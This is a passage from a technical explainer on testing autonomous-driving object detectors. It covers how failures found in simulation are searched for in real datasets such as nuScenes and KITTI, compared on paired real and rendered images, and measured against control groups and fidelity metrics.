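At each step, a solver checks whether any values of the unknowns, such as d, satisfy the program's equations and inequalities. Once a feature passes, the algorithm replaces it with the labelled value. This keeps the later steps small, whereas a single formula for the whole program soon becomes too large to solve. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of objects, because the algorithm may have to try many ways of matching the program's objects to those in the photograph. For example, three cars in a program can be matched to 20 cars in a photograph in 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways.

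As written, the example would match almost no real photographs. It requires the second car to be exactly in line with the camera car and both to face exactly along the road, but real cars are always a few centimetres or degrees off. Kim and colleagues used looser programs in their experiments. A camera car could face up to 15 degrees away from the road's direction, a car ahead could be up to a metre to either side, and "perpendicular" traffic could cross at 50 to 135 degrees. The engineer has to choose how wide to make these ranges, because wider ranges produce more matches but those matches resemble the original failure less.

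The definition also gives equal weight to likely and unlikely matches, so failure rates can differ between simulated and real images even without a domain gap. Suppose a detector misses 80% of cars 4 to 5 metres ahead and 5% of cars 5 to 10 metres ahead, in both simulated and real images. If the simulated distances are spread evenly from 4 to 10 metres, the detector misses 17.5% of the simulated cars. If only a tenth of the matched photographs show a car closer than 5 metres, it misses 12.5% of the real ones.

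### How well the search works

Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 images from nuScenes, a public dataset of labelled driving recordings, using a map of Boston and each object's position, heading and class. Three people searched the same images by hand for five scenarios, and the researchers kept only the images that all three chose.

| Scenario | Chosen by all three people | Returned by the algorithm |
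|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing towards or across the camera car | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing an intersection in front of the camera car | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against traffic, with a vehicle within 10 metres | 0 | 2 |
| Four vehicles on a two-lane road, two in each direction | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane on the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm returned all 49 images that the people had agreed on and 20 others. Of those 20, 12 were real matches that at least one person had missed. The other eight, all in the pedestrian scenario, were wrong because of errors in the labels. For example, one label put a pedestrian in the intersection when they were on the pavement nearby. In total, 61 of the 69 returned images (88%) were correct.

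An engineer can remove wrong matches in minutes by looking at the returned images. Missed matches are harder to catch, because finding them requires searching the whole dataset by hand. For example, the algorithm misses a true match if a label places a pedestrian on the pavement when the pedestrian is really in the intersection. The 49 agreed images included no such case.

The algorithm's search took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, so at least 68 minutes for all five. The people needed about an hour on average for all five, so at this scale the algorithm reduces the attention a person has to give the search but doesn't save time.

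Before drawing the 700 images, the researchers removed every image with more than four labelled objects, so that people would not overlook objects hidden behind others. This made the comparison with human judgement fairer, but it also excluded many of the crowded and occluded scenes in which detectors fail. No image could show a queue of five cars or a pedestrian stepping out of a large group. Traffic cones also counted as labelled objects, so a short row of them could exclude an image.

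### Searching video

A single photograph cannot show a failure that depends on movement, such as losing track of a car during a lane change. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to video. Its programs describe how a scene starts and how each road user behaves afterwards. In one, the car carrying the camera follows its lane until it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, then changes lane. The program draws that distance at random between 1 and 15 metres.

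The algorithm turns each behaviour into a state machine, which here has one state for following the lane and one for changing lanes. It then steps through the video's labels, keeping every state that the program allows and the labelled behaviour matches. If no state is left, that assignment of objects does not match that stretch of video.

In the paper's example, the stationary car is 20, 14, 10, 6 and 1.4 metres away at five successive steps. At 20 metres, the program allows only following the lane. At the other four distances it allows either behaviour, because the random threshold could be larger or smaller than the actual distance. The labelled sequence (follow, follow, change, change, follow) therefore matches. A video in which the car follows its lane throughout would also match, so a match does not guarantee a lane change.

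To test the method, the researchers watched 400 20-second nuScenes videos and assembled a set of five for each of four scenarios. The dataset does not label behaviours, so they predicted them with a neural network. They also gave the videos, with an English description, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are general-purpose models that accept images. These models scored a point for a matching video only if they also identified the objects involved.

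| Scenario | Algorithm | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane to avoid a stationary car | 5/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Waiting for an oncoming car, then turning left | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Passing a pedestrian who is walking in the lane | 5/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Yielding to a car, then turning right | 3/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| All videos | 16/20 (80%) | 12/20 (60%) | 9/20 (45%) |
| Average running time | 0.06 s | 41.19 s | 6.33 s |

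The algorithm outscores GPT-4o only because of the lane-change scenario. Without it, the algorithm and GPT-4o both score 11 out of 15. The two language models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. The algorithm is much faster partly because it reads prepared labels, while the models have to interpret images.

Wrong behaviour labels caused the algorithm's errors. For example, the network labelled one car as switching from a left turn to a right turn when it was only turning left. Large numbers of objects are again a problem. With eight objects in the program, the algorithm may have to try 8! = 40,320 assignments, and the search reached its 10-second limit.

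As with the photographs, the researchers did not run a detector on the videos they retrieved. In both papers, researchers wrote the traffic scenarios by hand rather than starting from a detection failure. The experiments show that an engineer can reliably find matching scenes when the labels are accurate, but they do not measure how often simulated failures recur on real images.

### What a matching layout leaves out

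The program for the car 4 to 10 metres ahead also sets the weather and a time between 10 pm and midnight. The nuScenes labels in the experiment contain neither, and the search ignores any feature that the labels lack, so a photograph taken at noon would match. The labels also lack colour and texture, so the search matches only the layout of the scene.

Searching by layout alone can mislead when a failure depends on appearance. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, tested detectors on street scenes from an image generator. In one scene, a green SUV partly hid a black sports car, and the detector classified the sports car as a boat. Changing only the sports car's colour corrected the error. A search by layout would return photographs of sports cars in every colour. The detector might handle most of them, and the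 tester could wrongly conclude that the failure was a renderer artefact.

Appearance also matters in real photographs. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) searched BDD100K, a large set of real driving images, for groups of pedestrians that a detector handled badly. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the worst groups. None of these is among the three features used in the nuScenes search.

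Testers can add some missing features by examining the images. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding groups of images on which a model makes errors, describes each object's occlusion, size, distance and visible share, using a few fixed answers for each, such as "partially occluded". Here, a tester would have to apply such descriptions to the true boxes, because an object that the detector missed has no predicted box. Each added feature also reduces the number of matching photographs.

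Sometimes the search finds no match, as with the car cutting in from the right. An empty result shows that the dataset lacks the scene, but it isn't evidence that the failure is spurious. Kim and colleagues suggest using such results to decide what data to collect next.

Real data with few dark scenes can make a pedestrian detector seem less sensitive to darkness than it is. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) measured brightness as the average number of electrons that light released in each pixel of the camera's sensor. On real photographs, the detector's accuracy hardly changed with brightness. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 labelled people had an average below 100 electrons, so the photographs provided little evidence about very dark scenes. The researchers then artificially darkened images of 500 well-lit people, imitating the sensor's noise. Mean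 average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10. Below 3.5 electrons, the detector found nobody. The researchers did not raise the gain to compensate, as a real camera might, so the exact figures may be pessimistic.

### Testing groups of scenes on real images

If exact matches are scarce, a tester can check whether a broad condition that worsens detection in simulation also worsens it in real images. *SHIFT* (2022), which presents a large simulated driving dataset, trained three detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. The mean average precision of one, Faster R-CNN, fell from 46.9% in clear daytime to 41.3% in rain, 21.0% in fog and 15.4% at night. Repeating the experiment with real images from BDD100K produced a similar pattern of decline and the same ranking of detectors.

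However, they trained a separate version of each detector on each dataset, so they were comparing two networks with the same architecture. We also can't learn much about a particular failure from results for a condition as broad as "night". And simulated and real results can follow a similar overall pattern but still differ greatly in some conditions, as the same researchers found for networks that assign a class to every pixel. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. With the standard confidence measure, the error was 64.7% on simulated night images and 48.6% on real ones, but 64.3% in simulated rain and 7.7% in real rain.

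Boreiko and colleagues found no real dataset that had both scenes matching their simulated failures and labels detailed enough to identify those scenes. So they cut cars out of real photographs and moved one in front of another, producing 600 images with different amounts of occlusion. They compared the effect of occlusion in these images with its effect in their generated scenes. The average rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 means identical order. This is good evidence that the relative results carry over, but rank correlation doesn't measure absolute rates and could be 1 even if every failure were twice as common in real images. The cut-outs also show cars only from the side and lack the shadows and reflections that two real cars would cast on each other.

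Image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without drawing a box around it, have had a more direct test. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated pictures from text and looked for descriptions that made a classifier fail unusually often. It misclassified 0.48% of generated flies and 4.11% of those on a flower, often as bees. They report that similar failures occurred with real pictures from Google Image Search. Search results are not a random sample of photographs, so they are better evidence that a failure can occur than of how often it does.

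In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) trained a network on real photographs, leaving out faces turned far to one side, and then tested it on rendered faces. It did markedly worse on faces turned to that side. Simulation can therefore expose a weakness that comes from real data, at least for faces and when the weakness is this large. The researchers did not test whether the network made the same errors on real faces.

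### Comparing matched photographs with a control group

Suppose a detector fails on 90 of 300 matched photographs (30%) and on 10% of the other photographs in the dataset. The simulation may have identified a kind of scene that is unusually difficult for this detector, or the objects in the matched photographs may simply be smaller or more hidden than average, which makes them harder for every detector.

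Different detectors often struggle with the same kinds of objects. *HiBug2* (2025) divided the cars and pedestrians in KITTI's photographs into groups by their attributes and ran four detectors on them. The 10% of groups with the worst results for each detector overlapped by 86% on average, so much of the difficulty lay in the photographs. A simulated failure in a hard scene would therefore often recur on real images even if the simulation had shown nothing specific about the detector.

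The real scene also has to match the simulated one in both object size and occlusion, because small objects and heavily hidden ones can have the same failure rate. In *Synscapes* (2018), a set of photorealistic rendered street scenes, a person 10 metres away who was 80% hidden was as hard to detect as a fully visible person more than 50 metres away. An engineer would respond to these two failures differently.

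A better test would therefore compare the failure rate on matched photographs with the rate on control photographs, which show objects of the same class, size and occlusion but do not match the program. If the detector fails on 28% of the controls, the layout accounts for almost none of the 30% failure rate on matched photographs. A control rate of 12% would mean that something about this kind of scene, beyond object size and occlusion, also causes failures on real images.

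In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) show how to choose the controls. They studied a network that labels every pixel in images from CARLA, and asked why it recognised some of the simulator's pedestrian models less well than others. To compare two groups of pedestrians, they matched each one in the smaller group with the most similar one in the other by distance, visibility, size and position in the image. They discarded pairs that differed too much and averaged the difference in accuracy over the rest. If a large difference between the groups almost disappears after pairing, the pedestrian model probably did not cause it. They found that the pedestrian model caused the difference in only some cases.

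Pais and colleagues used a similar method on real photographs. They paired each pedestrian in low light with a well-lit one of nearly the same size, then darkened the well-lit image to the same level. Most accuracy scores did not differ significantly between the real and artificial dark images. They did differ at an IoU threshold of 0.8, possibly because people draw less accurate boxes on dark photographs. This could also affect a comparison with controls, because the detector will appear to fail more often in whichever group has the less accurate hand-drawn boxes.

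The right controls depend on the claim being tested. Suppose a detector fails in simulation when one car partly hides another. To test whether occlusion itself causes failures in reality, the tester should compare partly hidden cars with fully visible cars of the same size. Controls that are equally hidden by something else, such as a wall or a tree, can only test whether cars are harder to detect behind other cars, because both groups have the same amount of occlusion.

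The tester also needs photographs that the detector was not trained on, since it may do unusually well on familiar images. The program's ranges should be final before the detector runs, or the tester could adjust them until the failure seems to recur. The tester should also watch for near-copies among frames from the same drive, because the nuScenes videos contain two frames per second and ten matches in a row may show almost the same scene.

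Photographs that match scenes the detector passed in simulation could serve as a second control group, to compare with photographs that match simulated failures. *3DB* (2021), a system for testing image classifiers on rendered objects, includes a similar comparison in which researchers physically rebuilt five failing and five passing scenes for each object. The classifier's results on the real photographs agreed with the simulated ones in 85% of cases. Because half the simulated scenes were failures, an uninformative simulation would agree about 50% of the time.

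The number of photographs needed is a practical obstacle. A tester needs about 290 independent matched photographs and as many controls to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 30% from one of 20% at the usual 5% significance level. If matches are as common as in the nuScenes test, the tester would have to search about 4,000 photographs for the pedestrian scenario, 29,000 for the vehicles crossing an intersection and 100,000 for driving against traffic. Using several controls for each match would lower these numbers somewhat. The car cutting in had no match among the test's 700 images, so there is no basis for estimating how many photographs that scenario would require.

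## Testing one detector on real and rendered images of the same scene

A photograph that matches a simulated failure shows the same kind of scene, but with different cars, light and background. Paired images remove most of these differences. The tester runs the same detector on a photograph and a rendering that have the same layout, poses and occlusion. If the detector finds a half-hidden car in the photograph but misses it in the rendering, the car's distance and occlusion cannot explain the different results.

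Paired real and rendered images differ in more than light and texture. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out four differences between a camera recording and a comparable simulation: the overall look of the image, the vehicle model, the road markings and the appearance of other road users. A rendered hatchback, for example, may be in the right position but have the wrong shape. Pairing the images therefore isolates the combined effect of the renderer and its 3D models, and only to the extent that the images line up.

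### Virtual copies of real videos

KITTI's recordings include laser measurements of each car's position, so a game engine can put a virtual car in the same place. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes Virtual KITTI, a reconstruction of five KITTI videos in the Unity engine. The videos show a crowded urban street, a road leading to a busy intersection, another intersection filmed by a stationary camera, a forest road and a motorway. The researchers computed the camera and car positions from KITTI's records, but placed trees, buildings and side roads by hand and set the sunlight by comparing shadows. The virtual cars therefore match the real videos more closely than the virtual backgrounds do.

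They trained a Fast R-CNN detector only on photographs, ran it on the real videos and their rendered copies, and passed its boxes to two trackers, programs that link the boxes of one car from frame to frame. Their main score, multi-object tracking accuracy, falls from 100% with every missed car, false box and confusion between two cars. The average score was 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the copies with one tracker, and 85.9% and 86.0% with the other.

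Part of this agreement arises because, for each pair of videos, the researchers searched for tracker settings that gave high accuracy on both versions and a small difference between them. The score also combines different kinds of error. At the intersection with the stationary camera, the first tracker scored 88.3% on both versions, but the detector missed 9.4% of the cars in the real video and only 4.6% in the copy. A higher rate of false boxes in the copy offset this difference.

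Gaidon and colleagues also added fog to the copies, and accuracy fell by 45 percentage points with one tracker and 57 with the other. The foggy copies have no real counterparts, so nobody can tell how much of that drop would recur. *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) rendered the same five videos with an upgraded engine and again found a small gap between the real videos and the copies. Lighting changes affected tracking less than in the first version. Since the traffic was the same, the older rendering may have caused some of the earlier effect.

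### When the labels disagree

Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a newer detector, YOLOv8, on the same material in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024). They ran a small and a large version, both trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, on all 2,116 frame pairs from Virtual KITTI 2. They accepted any box with an IoU of at least 0.25, because they cared more about finding vehicles than about how well the boxes fitted. The table gives the larger version's results, with the figure for photographs before the figure for renderings.

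| Scene | Average precision | Labelled vehicles | Missed vehicles | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded street | 0.75 / 0.63 | 2,898 / 5,327 | 345 / 1,681 | 3,028 / 913 |
| Road and intersection | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1,226 / 1,417 | 403 / 473 | 1,099 / 524 |
| Stationary camera | 0.63 / 0.66 | 762 / 747 | 163 / 147 | 571 / 211 |
| Forest road | 0.86 / 0.88 | 1,413 / 1,413 | 114 / 89 | 1,022 / 267 |
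| Motorway | 0.65 / 0.60 | 6,404 / 8,535 | 1,350 / 2,774 | 4,551 / 1,915 |

On the crowded street, the detector missed 12% of the labelled vehicles in the photographs and 32% in the renderings, but the renderings have 84% more labels. Software labelled the rendered vehicles automatically, including some that a person can hardly see, while KITTI's annotators left many hidden cars unlabelled. Identical detector behaviour on a car labelled only in the rendering therefore produces different error counts. If the detector draws a box around the car in both images, the box counts as false in the photograph and correct in the rendering. If it draws no box in either, the photograph has no error and the rendering has a miss.

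Equal numbers of labels don't guarantee that the real and rendered images match. The forest road has 1,413 labels in each version, yet one photograph shows at least five cars where its rendering shows three. The virtual camera also seems to tilt slightly upwards. To count recurring failures, a tester should first discard every object that isn't present and labelled in both images.

The scene with the road and intersection has an average precision of 0.50 in both the real and rendered images. The researchers found no significant difference when they treated the two as unrelated sets of frames (p = 0.484), but they found one when they compared each photograph with its own rendering (p = 0.014, against a threshold of 0.025). Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard frames, which makes a small but consistent shift easier to detect. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so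 there is less independent evidence than either test assumes. Both tests also compare averages, so the mean difference would be zero if the detector did better on the rendering in one frame and equally worse in the next.

### Equal averages, different failures

Suppose a tester has a photograph and a rendering of each of 100 cars, and the detector draws no false boxes.

| Cars | Number | In the photograph | In the rendering |
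|---|---|---|---|
| In deep shade | 18 | missed | found |
| With glossy paint | 18 | found | missed |
| Almost hidden behind a van | 2 | missed | missed |
| All others | 62 | found | found |

To compute average precision, the tester accepts the detector's boxes one at a time, from the most to the least confident, and plots precision against recall. The score is the area under the curve. For both the photographs and the renderings, precision stays at 100% until recall reaches 80%, when no boxes remain, so the average precision is 0.80.

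Of the 20 cars that the detector missed in the renderings, it missed only two (10%) in the photographs. Of the 80 that it found in the renderings, it missed 18 (22.5%) in the photographs. Cars missed in the renderings were therefore less likely than the others to be missed in the photographs. Retraining the detector on glossy cars would correct for a renderer artefact, and the detector would still miss cars in the shade.

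### Staged scenes and rebuilt poses

Real foggy photographs that match simulated fog are hard to find in existing recordings, but a test team can stage them. Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap*, set up one scenario on a proving ground and reproduced it in two simulators. They covered day, night, fog and rain in both the real and simulated versions, and ran the videos through a detector already in series production for automated driving. Using two simulators also helps to reveal renderer artefacts, which may appear in only one of them. Because the test used a single scenario, it can't show how the gap between simulation and reality varies from scene to scene.

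Reway later repeated proving-ground drives in a laboratory, with camera and radar sensors, by day, at night and in rain. In one set-up, the simulation stimulated the physical sensors, and in the other it sent data directly to the system that processes their output. The simulated results were mostly worse than the real ones, but the gap was smaller when the physical sensors were used. Reway concludes that some daytime tests could move into simulation, but that tests in bad weather need better weather models. A simulation that gives worse results than real drives probably shows false failures more often than it hides real ones, though it can still hide some. These results are also for cameras and radar combined, not for cameras alone.

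In both projects, people chose the scenes in advance. *3DB* (2021) instead searched for failures first. Its software varied the position and orientation of household objects in a 3D model of a studio, and the researchers then recreated equal numbers of failing and passing poses in the real studio. They used a phone app that overlaid a translucent copy of the rendering on the live camera picture, and adjusted each object until the two lined up.

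Photographs and renderings gave the same result for 85% of scenes, so between 70% and 100% of the simulated failures recurred in reality. Of every 100 scenes, 50 failed in simulation, 50 passed, and 15 had a different result in reality. If all 15 failed only in simulation, 35 of the 50 simulated failures recurred, or 70%. If all 15 failed only in reality, all 50 recurred. Across this range, a real failure was at least three times as likely after a simulated failure as after a simulated pass. This is strong evidence that an automated search can find failures that recur, but the network tested was a classifier, ResNet-18, not a detector.

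Agreement between the real and rendered images was better for the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill. The 3D scans could not capture how reflective a surface was and tended to store reflections as part of the object's colour, so the researchers corrected the materials by hand. Cars, which are largely painted metal and glass, may pose the same problem.

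The bowl also shows how much an unpaired comparison can mislead. When the pose and the room were the same, the virtual bowl was among the more reliable objects. An unpaired comparison suggests that it was useless for testing, because the classifier recognised 17.5% of renderings of the bowl in simple poses on a white background, but 84% of the photographs of bowls in ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on.

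### Reconstructions of recorded drives

Software can now do much of the work of building a virtual copy, which takes time by hand. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that learns the colour and density of every point in a scene from recorded images and can render the scene from new positions. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, reconstructed 111 nuScenes scenes. They held back some of the photographs, rendered the same views from the reconstructions, and ran three detectors on both the photographs and the renderings.

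These detectors estimate a three-dimensional box for each object. To measure consistency, the researchers treated the boxes from the photographs as the truth and scored the boxes from the renderings against them, counting two boxes as a match if they were within 2 metres of each other. They then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores to get the detection agreement, where 100 means the boxes were identical.

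| Detector | Mean average precision, photographs | Mean average precision, renderings | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2% | 13.5% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6% | 20.2% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4% | 29.1% | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer were almost equally accurate on photographs, but PETR lost about twice as much accuracy as BEVFormer on the renderings. The size of this loss depends on the detector as well as the renderer, so a simulator that is good enough for testing one detector may give misleading results for another.

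Detection agreement addresses the question more directly than a pair of averages, but it doesn't measure how often failures recur. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both images, neither has a box to compare, so the score omits the shared misses that a tester most wants to count. Boxes that appear in both versions can raise the score whether they are correct or false.

The image pairs cover daytime traffic in fairly dry weather. Lindström and colleagues excluded night and heavy rain because no such renderer could reproduce lens flare or water spray. Their software treated every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than walking pedestrians, so the renderings are probably least faithful for people.

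The researchers mainly wanted to make detectors less sensitive to faults in the renderings. After further training that included some rendered images, PETR's agreement rose to 70.7, but its accuracy on photographs fell from 38.6% to 35.1%. Retraining helps a tester only if the car uses the retrained network, because otherwise the simulation tests a different detector.

Paired images can validate a reconstruction along the route the car drove, but a search for failures also needs views away from that route, where it is most useful. In 14 scenes, Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual camera sideways and compared the detections with those from the original photographs, after correcting for the move. For a retrained BEVFormer, agreement fell from 77.4 with no shift to 68.3 at 1 metre and 59.5 at 2 metres. No photographs exist from the shifted positions, so some of the decline may come from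 harder views rather than worse rendering.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is a partial substitute because it measures image quality without needing an exact counterpart for each image. It compares statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. In the supplement to *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, FID's correlation with detection agreement on the shifted views is between −0.52 and −0.78. A tester can therefore treat a high FID as a warning that a scene's renderings are unreliable, but can't use it to identify which cars the detector will miss.

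### Counting errors object by object

In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) judge a synthetic image by whether it triggers the same error as its real counterpart. They define four kinds of fidelity for individual images, based on the pixels, the detector's internal features, its output, and the safety-relevant part of its output. If the detector misses a nearby pedestrian in the real image, a crude rendering in which it also misses the pedestrian is more faithful in the last sense than a photorealistic one in which it finds the pedestrian.

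The definition of output fidelity can be stated exactly. Let d be the description of a scene, R(d) the set of all real images that fit it, and f(x) the detector's output for an image x. A synthetic image s is faithful if some real image r in R(d) satisfies

D(f(s), f(r)) ≤ ε,

where D measures the distance between two outputs and ε is the allowed difference. For safety-aware fidelity, the two outputs must instead agree on every object that matters for safety.

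Similar pixels in the real and rendered images guarantee similar outputs only if the detector is robust, meaning that no change as small as the difference between the images can alter its output by more than a small tolerance ε. Neural networks often lack this robustness, so a difference too small for a person to notice can make the detector miss a car.

The words "some real image" make the definition lenient. Many photographs fit the description "a pedestrian 10 metres ahead at night", and a simulated miss counts as faithful if the detector fails on just one of them. The test is stricter in practice because a tester has a limited set of photographs and may not find that one. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment by pairing each synthetic image with a single real counterpart.

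The researchers took 90 KITTI photographs and used image-generation software to make three synthetic versions of each. The first imitated the look of the CARLA simulator, the second started from the outlines in the photograph, and the third started from a map of distances. Starting from real photographs keeps the layout nearly fixed, but it produces altered photographs rather than game-engine output. The researchers then ran three detectors on all the images, ignoring objects below a certain size because they assumed these were too distant to matter.

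In one example, the detector should find six nearby cars. It misses two of them in the photograph. In the synthetic version, it finds those two but misses a third. The synthetic image therefore gives false confidence about two cars and a false alarm about the third, since that failure does not recur in the photograph.

The table gives the total number of these disagreements over the 90 pairs. Each range runs from the best to the worst result across 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness, with each setting changed by at most 20%.

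| Detector | CARLA look | From outlines | From distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 105–123 | 216–231 | 230–240 |
| Faster R-CNN | 215–244 | 475–512 | 592–610 |
| SSD300 | 105–130 | 107–117 | 240–256 |

For SSD300 and the CARLA look, the worst settings produced 24% more disagreements than the best. The best settings also differed between detectors, so adjusting a simulator to suit one may make it less faithful for another. The researchers chose the settings and counted the errors on the same 90 pairs, so the improvement might be smaller on new images. The counts can rank the synthetic versions, but calculating a recurrence rate would also require the number of objects that the detector missed in both images of a pair.

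Cheng and colleagues also tried a looser pairing. They used ChatGPT to describe each photograph and an image generator, DALL·E 3, to draw a new picture from the description. They could not control how many vehicles appeared or where, so they could not match individual cars between the two images. They again had to compare an average, the share of nearby objects that the detector missed.

Even when a detector makes exactly the same errors on real and rendered images, the causes may differ. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) argues that earlier measures don't test whether a network reached the same output for the same reasons. Two images can produce similar overall activity inside the network while the decision depends on different features, so comparing overall activity isn't enough. When the detector misses the same car in both images, a more direct test would be to cover the same part of the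 car in each and run the detector again.

### Comparing similar objects instead of exact pairs

A detector's results on real and rendered images of the same scene can differ simply because the cameras are slightly misaligned. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, rendered the same virtual laboratory repeatedly, with random camera errors of about 1 degree and 1 centimetre. They then ran a detector based on YOLOv5 to find small red and green cones. The IoU for individual cones differed noticeably between renderings, although the overall distributions of IoU were more alike. Because every image came from the same renderer, a domain gap could not explain these differences. Before attributing a disagreement to the renderer, a tester could photograph the real scene twice from almost the same position and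 count how often the detector's results differ.

Elmquist and colleagues prefer to compare groups of similar objects:

1. They cut out a square of 120 by 120 pixels around a cone, using only its labels.
2. They collect all the real and simulated cones whose labelled squares overlap with it by at least 80%.
3. They compare the detector's IoU values for the two groups using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one distribution must shift to produce the other.
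4. They repeat this for every cone and average the distances.

They applied the method to a real laboratory and its virtual copy, with one detector trained on photographs and another on renderings. For the detector trained on photographs, real and simulated images differed about as little as two sets of real images did. The gap was much larger for the detector trained on renderings. The first result is encouraging for simulation testing, because testers would normally use a detector trained on photographs. But the test objects were cones, which are simple, and the room was in the detector's training data.

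The method can't show whether the detector misses the same cones in both domains. It also leaves out objects without a close counterpart in the other domain. Only about half the laboratory cones had a counterpart, and in a comparison with a simulated hallway, fewer than 20% of green cones did. Complicated arrangements had the fewest counterparts, and a detector may well fail most often on them.

In the second half of their study, Fokkinga and colleagues matched real and rendered scenes even more loosely. They rebuilt a real intersection in Eindhoven in Unity, but placed vehicles at random along its lanes instead of copying the recorded traffic. For each of four conditions, they compared 60 labelled photographs with 1,000 renderings. These are the average precisions for the larger YOLOv8.

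| Condition | Photographs | Renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Daylight and rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night and rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

In the simulation, darkness alone reduced the score by 0.17, and adding rain did not lower it further. On the real images, darkness alone reduced the score by 0.03, and the large drop came with rain at night. The simulated and real scores for rainy nights are close, but an engineer who relied on the simulation would blame the dark and overlook the rain. Some of the difference could also come from the vehicles, which were not the same in the two versions. For example, the detector often missed the simulated trucks or mistook them for cars, and the results were more alike when the researchers counted only cars.

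Some kinds of error occurred in both the photographs and the renderings. The detector regularly labelled vehicles in the top corners of the image as aeroplanes. It also missed distant cars, though more often in the renderings. These errors give engineers useful leads that average precision alone would not have revealed.

### Matching scenes by the wrong feature

A poor matching rule can make simulated and real results agree for reasons that have little to do with the images. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested steering networks offline, on fixed recordings instead of in a moving car. The networks made similar errors on real and simulated images, so they concluded that simulated images could replace real ones in offline tests. But they had matched the real and simulated sequences by steering angle, not by what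 the images showed.

On a straight road, the correct steering angle is close to zero, whether the road is an empty motorway at noon or a street lined with parked cars at dusk. A network that steers straight ahead makes a small error on both, so its errors will tend to be similar even if the scenes have almost nothing else in common.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella replicated the study in 2023 and reconsidered several of its assumptions. In *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, they found that predictions on simulated images came close to those on real ones when they used a neural network to make the simulated images more realistic. Failures on recordings were also consistent with failures in a moving car when they compared similar-looking images and used accurate labels. The dispute over offline testing isn't settled, and in 2026 Lambertenghi and colleagues still cited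 evidence that offline and online tests can differ in which inputs cause failures.

The equivalent mistake with a detector would be to pair a rendering with a photograph because each contains three cars. If the detector missed one car in each, the results would appear to agree, even though the missed car might be in full view in the rendering and hidden behind a bus in the photograph.

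## What textures and lighting in CARLA and GTA V do to detectors

Few measurements of the domain gap use paired images. More often, researchers train a network on game images, test it on photographs and report how much accuracy it loses. People cite these results when they argue about whether a simulator is realistic enough for testing detectors, although a detector tested in simulation has usually been trained on photographs. An average loss of accuracy also doesn't show which scenes caused it.

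### How game frames differ from photographs

GTA V and CARLA, which runs on the Unreal Engine, both build their cities from a limited set of textures and models. The same brick and asphalt textures repeat from street to street, and CARLA has only a few dozen vehicle models. Real cars of the same model differ in dirt, dents and stickers. Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) noted in *Driving in the Matrix* that light, colour and texture vary more in the real world than in GTA V. With so few vehicle models, a search for failures can also return mostly near-copies of one failure if the detector has trouble with a single model.

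Synthetic images also differ from photographs in their fine detail. An image can be described as a sum of brightness waves, where slow waves represent gradual changes, such as a clear sky, and fast waves represent detail, such as gravel. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* cites a finding that the strength of the fast waves varies less among synthetic images than among real ones, probably because synthetic textures are less varied.

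Game engines also approximate light. GTA V takes its reflections from a single view of the surroundings, so a car's paint can't show exactly what a real car in that position would reflect. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) credit CARLA with realistic lighting, shadows and materials, but say that simulators in general are still less varied than the real world. Generic materials lose the fine texture and reflectance of real surfaces, and simplified backgrounds can make the lighting unrealistic.

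Virtual cameras usually produce cleaner images than real ones. Noise in a real sensor varies with light, temperature and motion, but many simulators add random noise of a fixed strength, so a rendered night scene can be dark without being grainy. Exposure and tone differ because a game's designers choose them to please players, while a car's camera adjusts them to keep objects visible. Some simpler simulators, such as Gazebo Classic, leave out lens flare and colour fringing, so results from one engine may not apply to another.

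### How rendering can change what a detector finds

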